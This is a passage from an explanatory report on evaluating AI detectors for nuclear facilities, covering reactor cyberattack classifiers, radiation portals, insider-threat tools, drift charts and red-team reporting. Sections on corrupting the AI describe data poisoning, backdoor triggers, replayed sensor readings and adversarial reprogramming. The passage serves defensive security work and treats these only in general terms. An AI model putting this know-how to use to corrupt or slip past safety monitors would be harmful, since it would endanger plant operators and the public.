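A German team found a similar drop with ordinary faults instead of attacks. In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) tested 30 detectors, 26 of which used deep learning, on the same simulated process and on a small distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich. The plant ran in three scenarios with different chemicals. Its faults included clogging, overheating, broken instruments and operators' mistakes. The researchers caused some of these faults on purpose.

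They scored detectors mainly by F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of alarms that are real, with recall *R*, another name for the detection rate:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The average F1 was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the real plant, where no detector scored above 0.718 in any scenario. Hartung and colleagues give three reasons for the lower scores on the real plant. Simulated faults appear suddenly, whereas real ones usually develop slowly. Real sensors are 5 to 20 times noisier than simulated ones. A working control system also compensates for a fault, which partly hides it. This last effect was absent from Blakely's experiment because the controllers could not respond.

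Few researchers can make such comparisons, because companies rarely release plant data. The distillation data are part of *NoBOOM*, a public collection that also includes records from a working process at the chemical company BASF.

F1 is no better than the AUC for planning a control room's workload. It depends heavily on how common faults are in the test data, and a detector that flags every reading can score well if most readings are abnormal. *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (Hartung, Franks and colleagues, 2023), an earlier comparison on the simulator, included an untrained neural network. Its F1 was 0.933, the same as that of seven trained methods. Flagging every reading would give that score if 87.5% of readings were abnormal, so all eight methods may have done little more than flag every reading.

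In the distillation tests, between 25% and 41% of readings were abnormal, so a detector that flagged every reading would have an F1 score between 0.40 and 0.58 by the ordinary formula. The detectors' average scores in the three scenarios were 0.43, 0.54 and 0.63. The comparison is rough because the researchers used a version of F1 adapted to time intervals, but it suggests that many of the detectors had learned little that would help an operator. Faults are far rarer in a real plant, so an even larger share of the detectors' alarms there would be false.

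The two studies had different results for neural networks, and neither establishes which kind of detector a nuclear plant should buy. In all three of Hartung and colleagues' distillation scenarios, the best deep-learning method had a higher F1 than the best classical one. Comparing only the best methods favours the larger group, as it does in Blakely's study, but here that group is deep learning, with 26 entries against four. The family averages in Hartung and colleagues' *Supporting Information* are much closer. The classical methods came fourth of six groups by F1, 0.016 behind the leader, and first by area under the precision–recall curve.

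The two studies also differ on whether detector rankings carry over from one system to another. Blakely found some agreement between the rankings on his two processes, while Hartung and colleagues found that the order changed with the scenario and the measure. Blakely suggests that the results differ because Hartung's faults changed along with the plant, whereas he used the same attacks on both processes. One of Hartung's detectors, a forecasting network called LSTM-2S2-P, ranked 28th of 30 by F1 on the simulator, but on the real plant it ranked first in two scenarios and 28th in the third.

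## Purdue's research reactor: recognising cyberattacks and securing the model

Argonne's detectors only had to flag tampered readings. Operators also need to know whether they are facing a cyberattack or an equipment failure, and the two can look alike. *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (Dahm, Vasili and colleagues, 2025) describes two American incidents that both involved excessive network traffic. In 2003 a computer worm disabled a safety display at the Davis-Besse plant for five hours. In 2006 faulty equipment disrupted a network at Browns Ferry, and operators had to shut down the reactor by hand.

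Dahm and his colleagues at Purdue University in Indiana work with PUR-1, a research reactor that produces at most 10 kilowatts of heat, about a 300,000th of a large power reactor's heat output. It is the only American research reactor licensed with fully digital instruments and controls, so researchers can record more than 2,000 measurements from it at a time. In three experiments published in 2025, Dahm's team tested whether AI could detect an attack on the plant. They did not test whether the AI itself was secure, and a model that detects attacks very well can still be easy to tamper with.

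### Telling an attack from a malfunction

The first system combines three classifiers. One labels signals from the plant as normal or abnormal. Another checks for denial-of-service attacks, which flood the network with traffic. If the plant signals are abnormal, the third, a false-data classifier, labels them as either falsified or the result of another problem.

In the test scenario, an operator presses the shutdown button but the reactor keeps running, and an attacker may send false readings to hide this. The researchers simulated this without disabling the real shutdown system. They recorded 67 plant signals during about 56 hours of varied operation between August 2022 and June 2023, then altered copies of the data. In some copies, they replaced up to three signals with readings from genuine shutdowns. The tests also included floods of network traffic, which were real rather than simulated.

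The researchers trained the classifiers on 60% of a set of labelled examples of normal and abnormal conditions, and used 20% to choose settings and 20% for testing. They compared five kinds of model and chose random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Each decision used a 20-second window of data. The plant-signal classifier missed 6 of 1,252 abnormal windows and raised no false alarms on 37,560 normal ones. The other two classifiers made no mistakes.

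These results are less conclusive than they look. By the formula used for Sizewell B, 37,560 windows without a false alarm show only that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.008%, with 95% confidence. At one decision a second, that would allow about seven false alarms a day. The windows are also far from independent, because each shares 19 of its 20 seconds with the next. Unless developers assign whole stretches of the recording to either training or testing, a test window can be almost identical to a training window. When the researchers tested the three classifiers together, only three windows had false data and no flood. The system recognised all three, but a system that misses 63% of such windows would still have a 5% chance of recognising three out of three.

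A test with unfamiliar attacks gave much worse results. The researchers falsified two signals that they had not falsified together in training, and added a flood of traffic. The plant-signal classifier missed 361 of 1,540 abnormal windows (23%). The false-data classifier labelled every window as an attack, including all 5,981 that contained no false data, so it could no longer tell an attack from a malfunction. The traffic classifier still made no mistakes, but its task was easy because even the weaker floods raised traffic to 29 times its normal level, which a fixed limit would also have detected.

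### Finding the falsified signals

The other two Purdue methods are trained only on data from normal operation, so they do not need examples of attacks. Both are also meant to explain an alarm by identifying the signals that triggered it.

In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict the reactor's neutron count, a measure of its power, five seconds ahead. They used 200,000 seconds of data from 33 periods of operation, again keeping 40% for choosing settings and testing. The system raises an alarm if the average prediction error over the last 5 or 60 seconds is too large. The shorter average detects sudden changes and the longer one subtler changes.

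The researchers tested the system by falsifying one, two or five signals so that the reactor appeared to have shut down while it was still at high power. The system classified about 93% of all seconds in these records correctly, but it flagged only about 81% of the falsified seconds. Most of the seconds it missed were at the start, when the false readings were still close to the true ones. The researchers argue that false data do no harm until they differ appreciably from the truth. This reasonably justifies a short delay, but an attacker could move the readings away from the truth very slowly. The researchers left gradual drift and attacks that rescale a signal for later work.

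The system flagged 0.8% of seconds in normal operation, eight times the alarm budget in Argonne's test. At that rate it would flag about 700 seconds a day, although neighbouring seconds would often belong to the same alarm.

The method explains an alarm using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that divides the prediction error among the signals. It replaces parts of each signal with a baseline and calculates how the error changes. Signals copied from the same old recording tend to be consistent with one another but not with the genuine signals, which helps to identify the false ones.

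Three sets of handwritten rules then check for contradictions, such as a control rod that is supposedly moving while its recorded position stays the same. The researchers treat repeated contradictions as proof of an attack rather than a malfunction. But a stuck position sensor could break the same rule, and none of their test records included readings from a broken sensor.

In *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input, reconstructs it and raises an alarm if the reconstruction error is large. They trained the network on 34 complete runs of the reactor, from start-up to shutdown, and then on 20 rapid shutdowns. The simulated attacks replayed old readings from steady operation to hide a rapid shutdown. Each of the six test records contained between one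 and six replayed signals.

At the chosen alarm setting, the detector classified 96% to 98% of the seconds in these records correctly, and the explanation step identified 95% to 99% of the duration of each replayed signal. The detector flagged about 3% of normal seconds, or about 2,600 a day. The researchers considered results on both attack and normal data when they chose the setting, but a plant would usually have only normal data.

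Accuracy is again a misleading measure. Each replay lasted about 100 seconds in a record of about 800, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 87.5% of the time. With a stricter alarm setting, the tested detector's accuracy on the one-signal replay fell to 88%, barely above that level.

None of Argonne's detectors caught a replay at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Purdue's system had a much higher false-alarm rate and probably an easier task. The replays in its tests hid a large change in the reactor, and the researchers never altered three signals that show whether the rods are moving, so these contradicted the false signals. The researchers did not test an attack that also falsified those three. The explanation step compares each signal with the known course of a shutdown, so an operator could use it only where the correct behaviour is known in advance.

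### How an attacker could corrupt the AI

The Purdue researchers assumed that the attacker could not tamper with the multi-class system and knew nothing about the prediction method. Both assumptions favour the defender. The AI ran on a workstation in the outermost layer of the test network, where the researchers also connected the attacking computer. They published code and data for the two explainable methods, which lets other scientists check the work. However, a plant that adopted either method would have to assume that attackers might know how it works.

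The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, defines AI corruption as deliberate or accidental manipulation of data, hardware or software that makes an AI system give wrong results, stop working or reveal hidden information. Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections* (Sample and Eggers, 2020) contrasts this with an ordinary cyberattack, which may, for example, make a site's access control software fail. An attack on the site's AI may instead make it recognise an intruder as an employee, while everything appears to work.

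Sample and Eggers warn that an attacker can corrupt a model without inserting false data, by changing the quantity or grouping of genuine training examples. The model might then miss cracks in concrete or give urgent maintenance a low priority. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves correctly until it receives a particular trigger. The National Academies consider it infeasible to test a model against every possible trigger, so operators have to make tampering difficult.

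| What to protect | What an attacker could do | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Teach the model to ignore certain events | Record the origin of all data, restrict who can change them and keep test data separate |
| Model files | Alter or replace the model | Sign each approved version and check the signature before loading it |
| Software supply chain | Introduce a weakness through outside code | Require a list of components from the supplier and examine them before use |
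| Input signals | Send false or old readings | Authenticate the source and time of each reading and compare independent sensors |
| Update channel | Install a harmful version | Accept only signed updates, test them offline and keep the previous version |
| Operator display | Hide alarms or show false ones | Separate the display from office networks and keep conventional instruments beside it |

A cryptographic signature shows that a model file is the one the developer approved, but not that the training data were sound, so a developer can unknowingly sign a corrupted model. Authenticated signals have a similar limit, because a genuine sensor can send a correctly authenticated reading of a scene that somebody has tampered with.

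### Where the AI sits in the plant's network

The usual way to protect control systems is to separate them from other networks and let data flow only outwards. A device called a data diode can physically enforce this one-way flow. According to Dahm and colleagues, NRC guidance divides a plant's digital systems into five security levels and allows only outward communication from the two most protected. The IAEA also recommends five levels, with no data entering the most protected one.

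A monitor in a less protected network can receive readings through a one-way link but cannot send alarms back through it. It needs a separate display, which the operator must also protect. If the monitor is inside the protected network, its alarms have a shorter route, but every new version of the model has to come in from outside. A one-way link also doesn't check the readings, so it will pass on false ones.

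Existing nuclear guidance covers much of this. IAEA's *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* addresses suppliers and contractors as well as operators, and applies throughout a facility's life. Guidance on the weaknesses specific to AI is less developed. The agency has started a research project on the computer security of AI in nuclear facilities, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2026) reports that a panel at the agency's computer security conference in May 2026 was still discussing the challenges of regulating this area.

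The most detailed official advice is for industrial control systems in general. Nine security agencies from seven countries, led by America's CISA and its Australian counterpart, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They recommend sending data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to that network, getting a list of software components from suppliers, and making sure that operators can switch AI features off. They also advise operators to set performance limits below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They say that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such systems.

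The advice is for operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real events, but it is voluntary and sets no limit on false alarms. Its worked example, an AI tool for maintaining a generator, requires only that false alarms be "rare", although it limits the tool to 80% of network bandwidth and sets a target of 25% less downtime.

### What a red-team test should report

Operators can check these protections by having a red team attack the system. The team should have no ties to the supplier, as ONR expects of those who examine conventional safety software, and should work on a realistic copy rather than a running plant. Sample and Eggers want more extensive testing where failure would have worse consequences. A statement that the system "passed" is of little use without four other pieces of information.

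**The attacker's access and knowledge.** Someone who can only alter what a camera sees poses a different threat from an intruder on the office network or an employee with a copy of the model, and a good test result against one is no evidence about the others. The National Academies doubt that attacks requiring unrestricted access to a model would be practical against a well-protected system, but they warn that an attacker can develop an attack on a similar, more accessible model and then use it on the real one. Testers can describe the attacks they tried using the common terms in NIST's published catalogue, which covers every stage from training to use, according to HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations*.

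If 300 independent attempts all fail, the Sizewell B formula gives 95% confidence that attempts of this kind succeed less than about 1% of the time. But if the true rate were 1%, an attacker who also made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The report should therefore give the number of attempts, the time and skill involved, and how many attempts the plant's staff noticed. An attacker who can practise on a copy of the model may be able to make an almost unlimited number of attempts.

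Evaluators should report the detector's worst result for any class of attack beside the average. As in Argonne's test, an average can hide a class that the detector misses, and an attacker who knows this will choose that class. At Purdue, the false-data classifier was perfect on familiar attacks and useless on unfamiliar ones, so an average of the two would have described neither. Each class needs enough attempts to support its own result.

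After developers fix a model, the team that attacked it should repeat its old attacks and also devise new ones. Developers can easily block the exact attacks in a report without removing the weakness behind them, and the National Academies found that defences built for known attacks do not work against new ones. They also found that making a model more resistant to attack often reduces its ordinary performance, so testers have to measure the false-alarm and detection rates again.

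Companies use red teams on chatbot classifiers too, but a plant's red team also has to test what happens after an attack succeeds. For backdoors, the National Academies suggest using a simulated backdoor to make the model fail and checking whether a separate monitor detects the failure. The team should also test whether the plant returns to conventional control when the AI is wrong but still running.

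### Does AI make a plant harder or easier to attack?

VCDNP's *AI and Security of the Nuclear Supply Chain* (2025) describes both how AI can strengthen nuclear security and how AI systems inside facilities can become targets.

Stuxnet, malware that destroyed equipment at a uranium enrichment plant, is the best argument for using AI to detect cyberattacks. As Vasili and colleagues recount, it replayed normal readings to the monitoring system while the sabotage continued. Normal readings do not trigger an alarm with fixed limits, but a model that compares many signals may detect inconsistencies among them.

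Conventional rules can sometimes detect this too. In the Purdue prediction experiment, every point that the network flagged during the one-signal attack also broke a handwritten rule, but only about a quarter of those flagged during the two-signal attack did. The researchers reported the rules' results only for points that the network had already flagged, so it is unclear how much the rules would have caught alone. An operator should test the rules alone before crediting the AI with the whole benefit.

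However, each AI system also adds software, suppliers and often a new network connection. CISA is particularly concerned about connections that attackers can reach from the internet. Most of this added risk is still familiar. Sample and Eggers rated none of the AI-specific attacks they listed as more serious than standard cybersecurity risks, and the National Academies say that conventional threats often dominate.

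The case for an AI monitor is therefore good when it only receives data through a one-way link and operators still rely on the existing alarms. An attacker who silences the monitor then removes only an extra warning. The attacker could also make it raise false alarms, so operators should confirm its alarms on other instruments before shutting down the reactor.

The risk is greater if the AI controls equipment, because an attacker who corrupts it can then affect the reactor directly. *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense*, from Idaho National Laboratory and Georgia Tech, covers theft of information from a model, hidden triggers, and attacks that make a model perform a different task. An operator who wants AI control would need an independent interlock like the one on the cooling valve, on a separate network that the AI's updates cannot reach,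 and the red team should attack the interlock as well.

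## Monitoring for smuggling, proliferation and insiders: rare events and changing data

The Purdue researchers could create as many test attacks as they needed, but officials who look for smuggled nuclear material, secret weapons work or dishonest employees have very few real cases to test with. They also have to keep a detector working for years while the traffic, staff and equipment around it change.

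### Testing with almost no real events

In *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (2023), Anderson, Stewart and colleagues from four American national laboratories explain why the usual test, on data that developers set aside during training, works badly for nonproliferation (preventing the spread of nuclear weapons). Their main concerns are sparse data, test information that leaks into development, and performance measures that do not match how people will use the model.

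Suppose an agency has records of 20 smuggling attempts and sets aside four to test a detector. A detector that catches all four looks perfect, but one that misses half of all attempts would catch all four about 6% of the time. In cross-validation, developers rotate which records they set aside, so that each of the 20 is used once for testing. But this can't test the detector on a smuggling method that appears in none of the records.

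Small test sets also quickly become less reliable with reuse, because each use leaks information about the test into the design. Suppose developers try 20 versions of a model on ten known cases and keep the best, and each version actually detects 80% of attempts. Any one version has an 11% chance of catching all ten by luck. If the versions err independently, there is a 90% chance that at least one will catch all ten. The developers would then in good faith report perfect detection for a model that misses one attempt in five.

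Accuracy alone may not help an agency choose between models. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, trained a language model to sort scientific abstracts into 60 disciplines, as part of an effort to follow nuclear research in other countries. The researchers compared three ways of expressing the model's uncertainty, after tuning all three so that their confidence scores were about equally reliable. All three were 67% to 69% accurate, but the model's list of plausible disciplines included the right one for 70% of abstracts with one method, 80% with another and 83% with the third. The 83% method took 217 minutes to run, and the 80% method took a minute and a half. An analyst with thousands of papers to sort would probably choose the faster method. Argonne's alarm budget also works by fixing one measure and then comparing the others.

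### The model that saw curtains

In another of the laboratories' cases, a model could pass a check for the wrong reason. Oak Ridge National Laboratory worked on models that classify spectrograms, pictures of how the frequencies in a signal change over time. The researchers took a model that other developers had trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on spectrograms.

To find out whether the model had learned the right features, the researchers mapped the parts of each picture that most influenced its answer. Experts expected these maps to show vertical stripes, so stripes counted as evidence that the model was working as intended.

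But the original model, which had been trained only on photographs, sometimes produced the same stripes. The researchers found that it was classifying the spectrograms as "curtains", one of the categories it had learned from the photographs. An inspector who looked only at the maps could have approved a model that had learned nothing about the task. Engineers can guard against this by also running every such check on an untrained model or one trained for an unrelated task. If that model passes too, the check is only weak evidence that a model has learned the task.

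The same project shows how little data these tests may have. The researchers added noise to the spectrograms and compared an ordinary model with one designed to resist noise. With light noise, the ordinary model scored 84.38% and the noise-resistant model 87.5%. Every score they published is a multiple of one thirty-second, which would fit a test set of only 32 spectrograms. If so, the noise-resistant model got 28 right and the ordinary model 27. The noise-resistant model had a larger advantage at some higher noise levels (13 right against 8), but the ordinary model did slightly better at one.

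### How many lorries a false-alarm rate would stop

Radiation portals have much more data, nearly all of it about harmless cargo. A portal has sensor panels on both sides of a lane and raises an alarm if a passing vehicle or container emits more radiation than a set level. US Customs and Border Protection had 1,250 portal systems in October 2020, according to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2022). Officers must find the cause of every confirmed alarm.

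More than 20 million cargo containers and 100 million vehicles pass through American ports and border crossings each year, according to *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (US Government Accountability Office, 2022). If each passes through one portal, the number of harmless loads stopped per day is roughly as follows.

| False-alarm rate | Containers stopped per day | Vehicles stopped per day | Total |
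|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 548 | 2,740 | 3,288 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 55 | 274 | 329 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 27 | 33 |

If one container a year held smuggled nuclear material, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 20,000 needless container searches for each real one, even with perfect detection. Traffic is concentrated at a few large ports, so the alarms would not be spread evenly over the 1,250 portals. If they were, 329 alarms a day would be about one per portal every four days, which officers could manage. The actual number of alarms has also been higher. GAO counted hundreds of thousands a year, and 300,000, for example, would be about 820 a day.

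Most of these are "nuisance alarms", caused by goods that are naturally slightly radioactive, such as ceramics, fertiliser and granite. Portals often use plastic detectors, which are cheap and sturdy but measure the energy of radiation poorly. A portal whose alarm depends only on the total amount of radiation cannot distinguish these goods from weapons material, according to *The use of artificial neural networks in PVT-based radiation portal monitors*, an early attempt to solve the problem with machine learning.

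The border agency has since added machine-learning software to at least 60 portals at seaports. Officials told GAO that the software had cut nuisance alarms tenfold at one port. It is also meant to detect threats better, but GAO gives no detection rate for it. Without one, the tenfold cut is hard to judge, because any detector raises fewer alarms when its alarm threshold is set higher.

For a simple alarm that compares each reading with the normal background, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also detects fewer smuggled sources. *Operational Guidelines for Use of Radiation Portal Monitors in Nuclear Facilities* gives a false-alarm rate of one in 741 for a threshold three standard deviations above background, and one in 31,574 for a threshold of four. Moving from three to four therefore removes 98% of these false alarms. But if a smuggled source typically raises the reading by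 four standard deviations, the change lowers the detection rate from about 84% to 50%.

Simpler improvements are also worth testing. A revised method of setting the alarms that ignores more low-level radiation cut alarms at seaports by an average of 78%, according to Nextgov's *Lab reduces false radiation alarms at ports* (2016). An agency considering machine learning should compare it with portals already using these settings, at the same detection rate.

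Testing detection is harder because developers usually have to simulate the threats. *Comparison of Supervised and Un-Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms for Threat Detection*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that models trained on simulated threats do worse when real threats differ from the simulation. Testers who use the same simulator as the developers will miss this drop in performance. The Los Alamos researchers therefore also tried anomaly detectors, which need no examples of threats.

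### What the official false-alarm test leaves out

American standards for radiation detectors commonly allow at most one false alarm per 1,000 "occupancies", or passages through the detector. To show with 95% confidence that a detector meets this limit, testers need 2,995 consecutive occupancies without an alarm, as Leber and Pibida calculate in the NIST guide *False Alarm Testing for Radiation Detection Systems* (2020). This number agrees with the Sizewell B formula.

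A good portal can easily fail a test this strict. If its real false-alarm rate is one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 occupancies without an alarm. Leber and Pibida therefore also give longer tests that allow some alarms but give the buyer the same level of confidence that a portal meets the limit. With 16,959 occupancies and up to ten alarms allowed, the same portal would have a 77% chance of passing.

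However, testers run this trial with no radioactive source present. In a sample specification in the operational guidelines, they block the portal's occupancy sensor for four seconds at a time so that the portal behaves as if a vehicle were there. The trial measures how often random variation in background radiation sets off the alarm, so a portal that passes could still stop every lorry carrying granite. IEEE (2026) has since published a new edition of the standard for portals, N42.35-2025, but a buyer of machine-learning software still needs a separate limit for nuisance alarms and a test on a realistic mix of cargo.

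The limit also has to suit the people who answer the alarms. The Department of Homeland Security expected its next portals to have up to 99% fewer nuisance alarms than the oldest ones, according to GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016). Instead, the new portals produced more nuisance alarms in tests than the existing fleet. In 2020 the border agency and the office buying the portals had agreed to allow nearly twice the existing rate, and the new portals met that requirement in October 2021. Border officials still told GAO that the rate was unacceptable because it would add 30 to 40 minutes of searches per portal per day. For the 216 portals on order, that is 108 to 144 hours of work a day.

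The border officials thought a requirement to detect improbable threats had contributed both to the extra alarms and to delays in the programme. The buying office disagreed about the delays. Both hoped machine learning could reduce alarms after installation, though nobody knew how long that would take. The buying office has since dropped a planned second phase, and GAO says the office is still trying to reduce nuisance alarms in the first.

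### What a false accusation costs

A false alarm about an employee can damage a reputation or end a career, which is more serious than delaying a delivery to search a lorry. Detecting insiders is still important, because they carried out or assisted in virtually all nuclear thefts whose circumstances are known (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025). *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, their report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, covers tools that check identities, score people's records, watch behaviour, look for signs of drinking or fatigue, control access and examine nuclear material accounts.

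One experiment it describes used a digital copy of a research reactor to detect signs of proliferation and classified 99% of cases correctly. Baweja and colleagues warn that even tools with such high scores can fail when the event is rare. Suppose a tool with a false-alarm rate of 1% reviews each of 2,000 employees once a month. It will raise about 20 false alarms a month, or 2,400 over ten years. If one employee steals material in that time and the tool catches him, investigators will have had about 2,400 false leads and one real one.

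If these errors are independent, an innocent employee has about a 70% chance of at least one flag in ten years. But the tool is more likely to flag the same people repeatedly, perhaps because they work at night or have an unusual job. This is worse for them because a manager may treat repeated flags as stronger evidence, even though they all come from the same mistake.

Baweja and colleagues describe several ways innocent people can attract suspicion. Behaviour monitors may flag cultural differences or neurodivergent behaviour, and a tool for detecting intoxication may flag a disability or illness. Someone could also manipulate a system to get a colleague into trouble. An accusation can even reduce safety if it removes someone the plant needs.

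They conclude that AI should not be used to predict insider threats at all, wherever an organisation applies it. Trained evaluators should make the decisions, with AI only supplying information, and must be able to explain any decision that affects someone's livelihood. The recommended safeguards include:

- several reviewers with different backgrounds for each behavioural alert;
- medical review and independent evidence before anyone acts on a suspicion of impairment;
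- a record of the specific behaviour that triggered an alert, kept apart from what the algorithm inferred from it;
- independent oversight to stop managers from targeting individuals.

The line between prediction and information is not always clear. The report also discusses tools that give each person an overall risk score, which is close to a prediction whatever the supplier calls it. Baweja and colleagues are more doubtful about these tools than about those that identify specific issues someone can check, such as an undisclosed conviction. They think poor performance may be an insurmountable obstacle to scoring trustworthiness.

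Supervisors and colleagues also make mistakes and have prejudices, and software may apply the same criteria to everyone. But if its training records reflect past prejudice, the software will apply that prejudice consistently. Testers should therefore measure errors and bias in both the software and human judgments, rather than assume that the software is fairer.

### Three ways the data can change

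A detector that passes a fair test may still become unreliable if its inputs change, the event it detects becomes more or less common, or the same signal comes to mean something different.

Large cargo scanners have caused the first problem at American borders. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) bought 150 between 2020 and 2024 but installed only 50, partly because the scanners interfered with radiation portals, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Dinged on Port of Entry Inspections in OIG Report*. GAO reports that the Department of Homeland Security tested a fix at a factory in December 2025 and planned a field test by the end of 2026.

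Extra background radiation can hide a source as well as cause false alarms. Suppose the normal background is 400 counts. The standard deviation of a radiation count is roughly the square root of its average, in this case 20, so an alarm set four standard deviations above background goes off at 480. A source that adds 100 counts will usually set it off. If a new machine nearby raises the background to 900, the standard deviation becomes 30 and the alarm setting rises to 1,020. The same source now brings the total to about 1,000 counts, which usually won't set off the alarm.

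A change in the base rate changes the share of alarms that are real, even though the detector's error rates stay the same. If a government lost control of a store of nuclear material and smuggling became ten times as common, that share would rise from one in 1,011 to about one in 102 for the detector in the opening example. The earlier tests would still be valid, but the alarm setting might no longer be right, because officials would have more reason to accept extra searches in return for catching more smugglers.

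The same signal can mean different things at different times. While a reactor is operating, cameras regularly record cranes moving fuel containers, and a model learns that this is normal. After the reactor has closed and its owner has declared all the fuel removed, the same movement would need an urgent explanation. This change can't be detected from the pictures alone, so somebody has to tell the developers that the plant has closed, and they have to change and retest the model.

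### A chart for slow changes

Operators can detect some kinds of drift with a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small deviations until their total is too large to be chance. The operational guidelines recommend testing a portal every day with a radioactive source that should set off the alarm. If the operator also records each reading, the chart can reveal a gradual loss of sensitivity long before the portal fails the daily test.

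Suppose the source normally gives a reading of 1,000, with a standard deviation of 40. Each day, the operator calculates how far the reading falls short of 1,000 in standard deviations, *x*, and updates a running total, *S*:

new *S* = the larger of 0 and (old *S* + *x* − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 stops ordinary variation from building up. The total never goes below zero, so earlier good days cannot hide a later decline. The operator investigates when *S* exceeds a warning level *h*, set here at 4.

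| Day | Reading | Shortfall *x* | Running total *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1,030 | −0.75 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 950 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 940 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 970 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 930 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| 7 | 920 | 2.00 | 4.75 |

The chart gives a warning on day seven, although no reading was more than two standard deviations below normal.

The chart has false alarms of its own, and a higher warning level makes them rarer but delays the real warnings. If the true loss is δ standard deviations, and the readings are independent and normally distributed, a standard approximation for the average number of days until a warning is

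(e^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) / (2Δ²), where Δ = δ − 0.5 and *b* = *h* + 1.166

When Δ is zero, the average is *b*². In this example, a 4% loss of sensitivity is one standard deviation.

| Warning level *h* | Average time between false warnings | Average delay after a 4% loss | Average delay after a 2% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 days | 6 days | 17 days |
| 4 | 338 days | 8 days | 27 days |
| 5 | 938 days | 10 days | 38 days |
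| 8 | 52 years | 16 days | 84 days |

An operator with 20 portals would get a false warning about every 17 days at level 4 and every 47 days at level 5. A fixed limit three standard deviations below normal would give one false warning per portal every 741 days and take 44 days on average to detect a 4% loss. A fixed limit reacts faster to a sudden breakdown, so using both makes sense.

The chart can also mislead if the test itself changes. A caesium-137 source loses about 4.5% of its strength in two years, and the portal would appear to be failing unless the operator corrected for that loss.

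Operators can chart other quantities in the same way, such as the background level or the daily number of alarms. Anderson and colleagues suggest monitoring the spread of a model's confidence scores, which may reveal a change in the data. None of these quantities shows whether the model can still detect smuggling.

### Why lost detection goes unnoticed

If a portal starts to raise twice as many false alarms, officers know within a day, because they have to investigate each one. Their findings also label the data by recording what caused each alarm, such as granite or fertiliser. But if a portal misses a smuggled source, nobody opens the container, and the record lists it as harmless.

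Suppose one smuggler a year tries to cross a particular border, and the detection rate there falls from 90% to 45%. Over five years, officers would catch two or three smugglers instead of four or five. Since they don't know how many tried, they couldn't tell whether detection had got worse or smuggling had become rarer. The drop in detection could even look like an improvement, because a less sensitive portal also raises fewer nuisance alarms. Retraining the model on these records would make detection worse by teaching it that the missed cargo was normal.

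Testers can supply the missing labels by planting events whose correct answer they know. According to the operational guidelines, 14 detections in 20 trials show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 50%, and showing a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence requires 60 detections in 60 trials.

At one planted source a week, 60 trials take more than a year, and drift can lower the detection rate in the meantime. If detection fell from 95% to 70%, the portal would still have a 24% chance of catching all four sources in the next month. Over a year it would miss about 16 sources instead of two or three. An agency can notice a fault in shared software much faster by combining results from all its portals, since 1,250 portals tested weekly produce 1,250 results a week. The combined results would hide a fault in a single lane, so the agency also needs a chart for each lane.

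The planted events have to be hard enough to test the machine-learning software that dismisses nuisance alarms. A bare source in an empty lane is useful for checking the sensors, but the software is more likely to fail when a source is hidden in a load of ceramics. Officers should not know which loads are tests, though a supervisor must be able to stop a test before it becomes an emergency. Developers should also keep the planted events out of the training data, or the model may learn to recognise the test objects instead of smuggled material.

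The same approach works for material accounts. Baweja and colleagues recommend regular tests with realistic diversions of different sizes, including both sudden thefts and slow ones. Testers can insert these into a copy of the records, leaving the official accounts unchanged. Behaviour monitors are harder to test because somebody has to play a dishonest employee convincingly, and nobody knows how closely the act resembles a real insider's behaviour.

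### When to stop relying on the model

A portal that misses its daily test source or reports a fault should stay out of use until somebody repairs it. A warning from a cumulative-sum chart is weaker evidence of a problem, since some warnings are false, but officers can return to the conventional alarm settings while they investigate. They should also return to those settings before a known change, such as the arrival of a new scanner, and keep them until the model has passed a test in the new conditions.

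The model should be withdrawn altogether if there is stronger evidence, namely that its detection rate on planted events has fallen below the required level, either overall or for one important kind of event, or that false alarms exceed the number staff can investigate properly. Raising the alarm setting would solve only the false-alarm problem and might lower the detection rate. For access controls such as face recognition, Baweja and colleagues also recommend suspending the system if its performance differs between demographic groups.

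Falling back on the older method is easy only if it still works. Baweja and colleagues advise organisations to keep their traditional accounting methods and practise using them. At the port where software cut nuisance alarms tenfold, switching it off could mean ten times as many searches the next morning. Managers who have moved the extra officers elsewhere will be tempted to wait for more evidence before switching it off. They should therefore set the limits for withdrawing the software before installing it, and keep enough trained staff available to act on them.

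## Anthropic's classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear stockpile, tested their classifier on invented conversations because they could not test it with a real bomb-maker. When they announced the classifier in August 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

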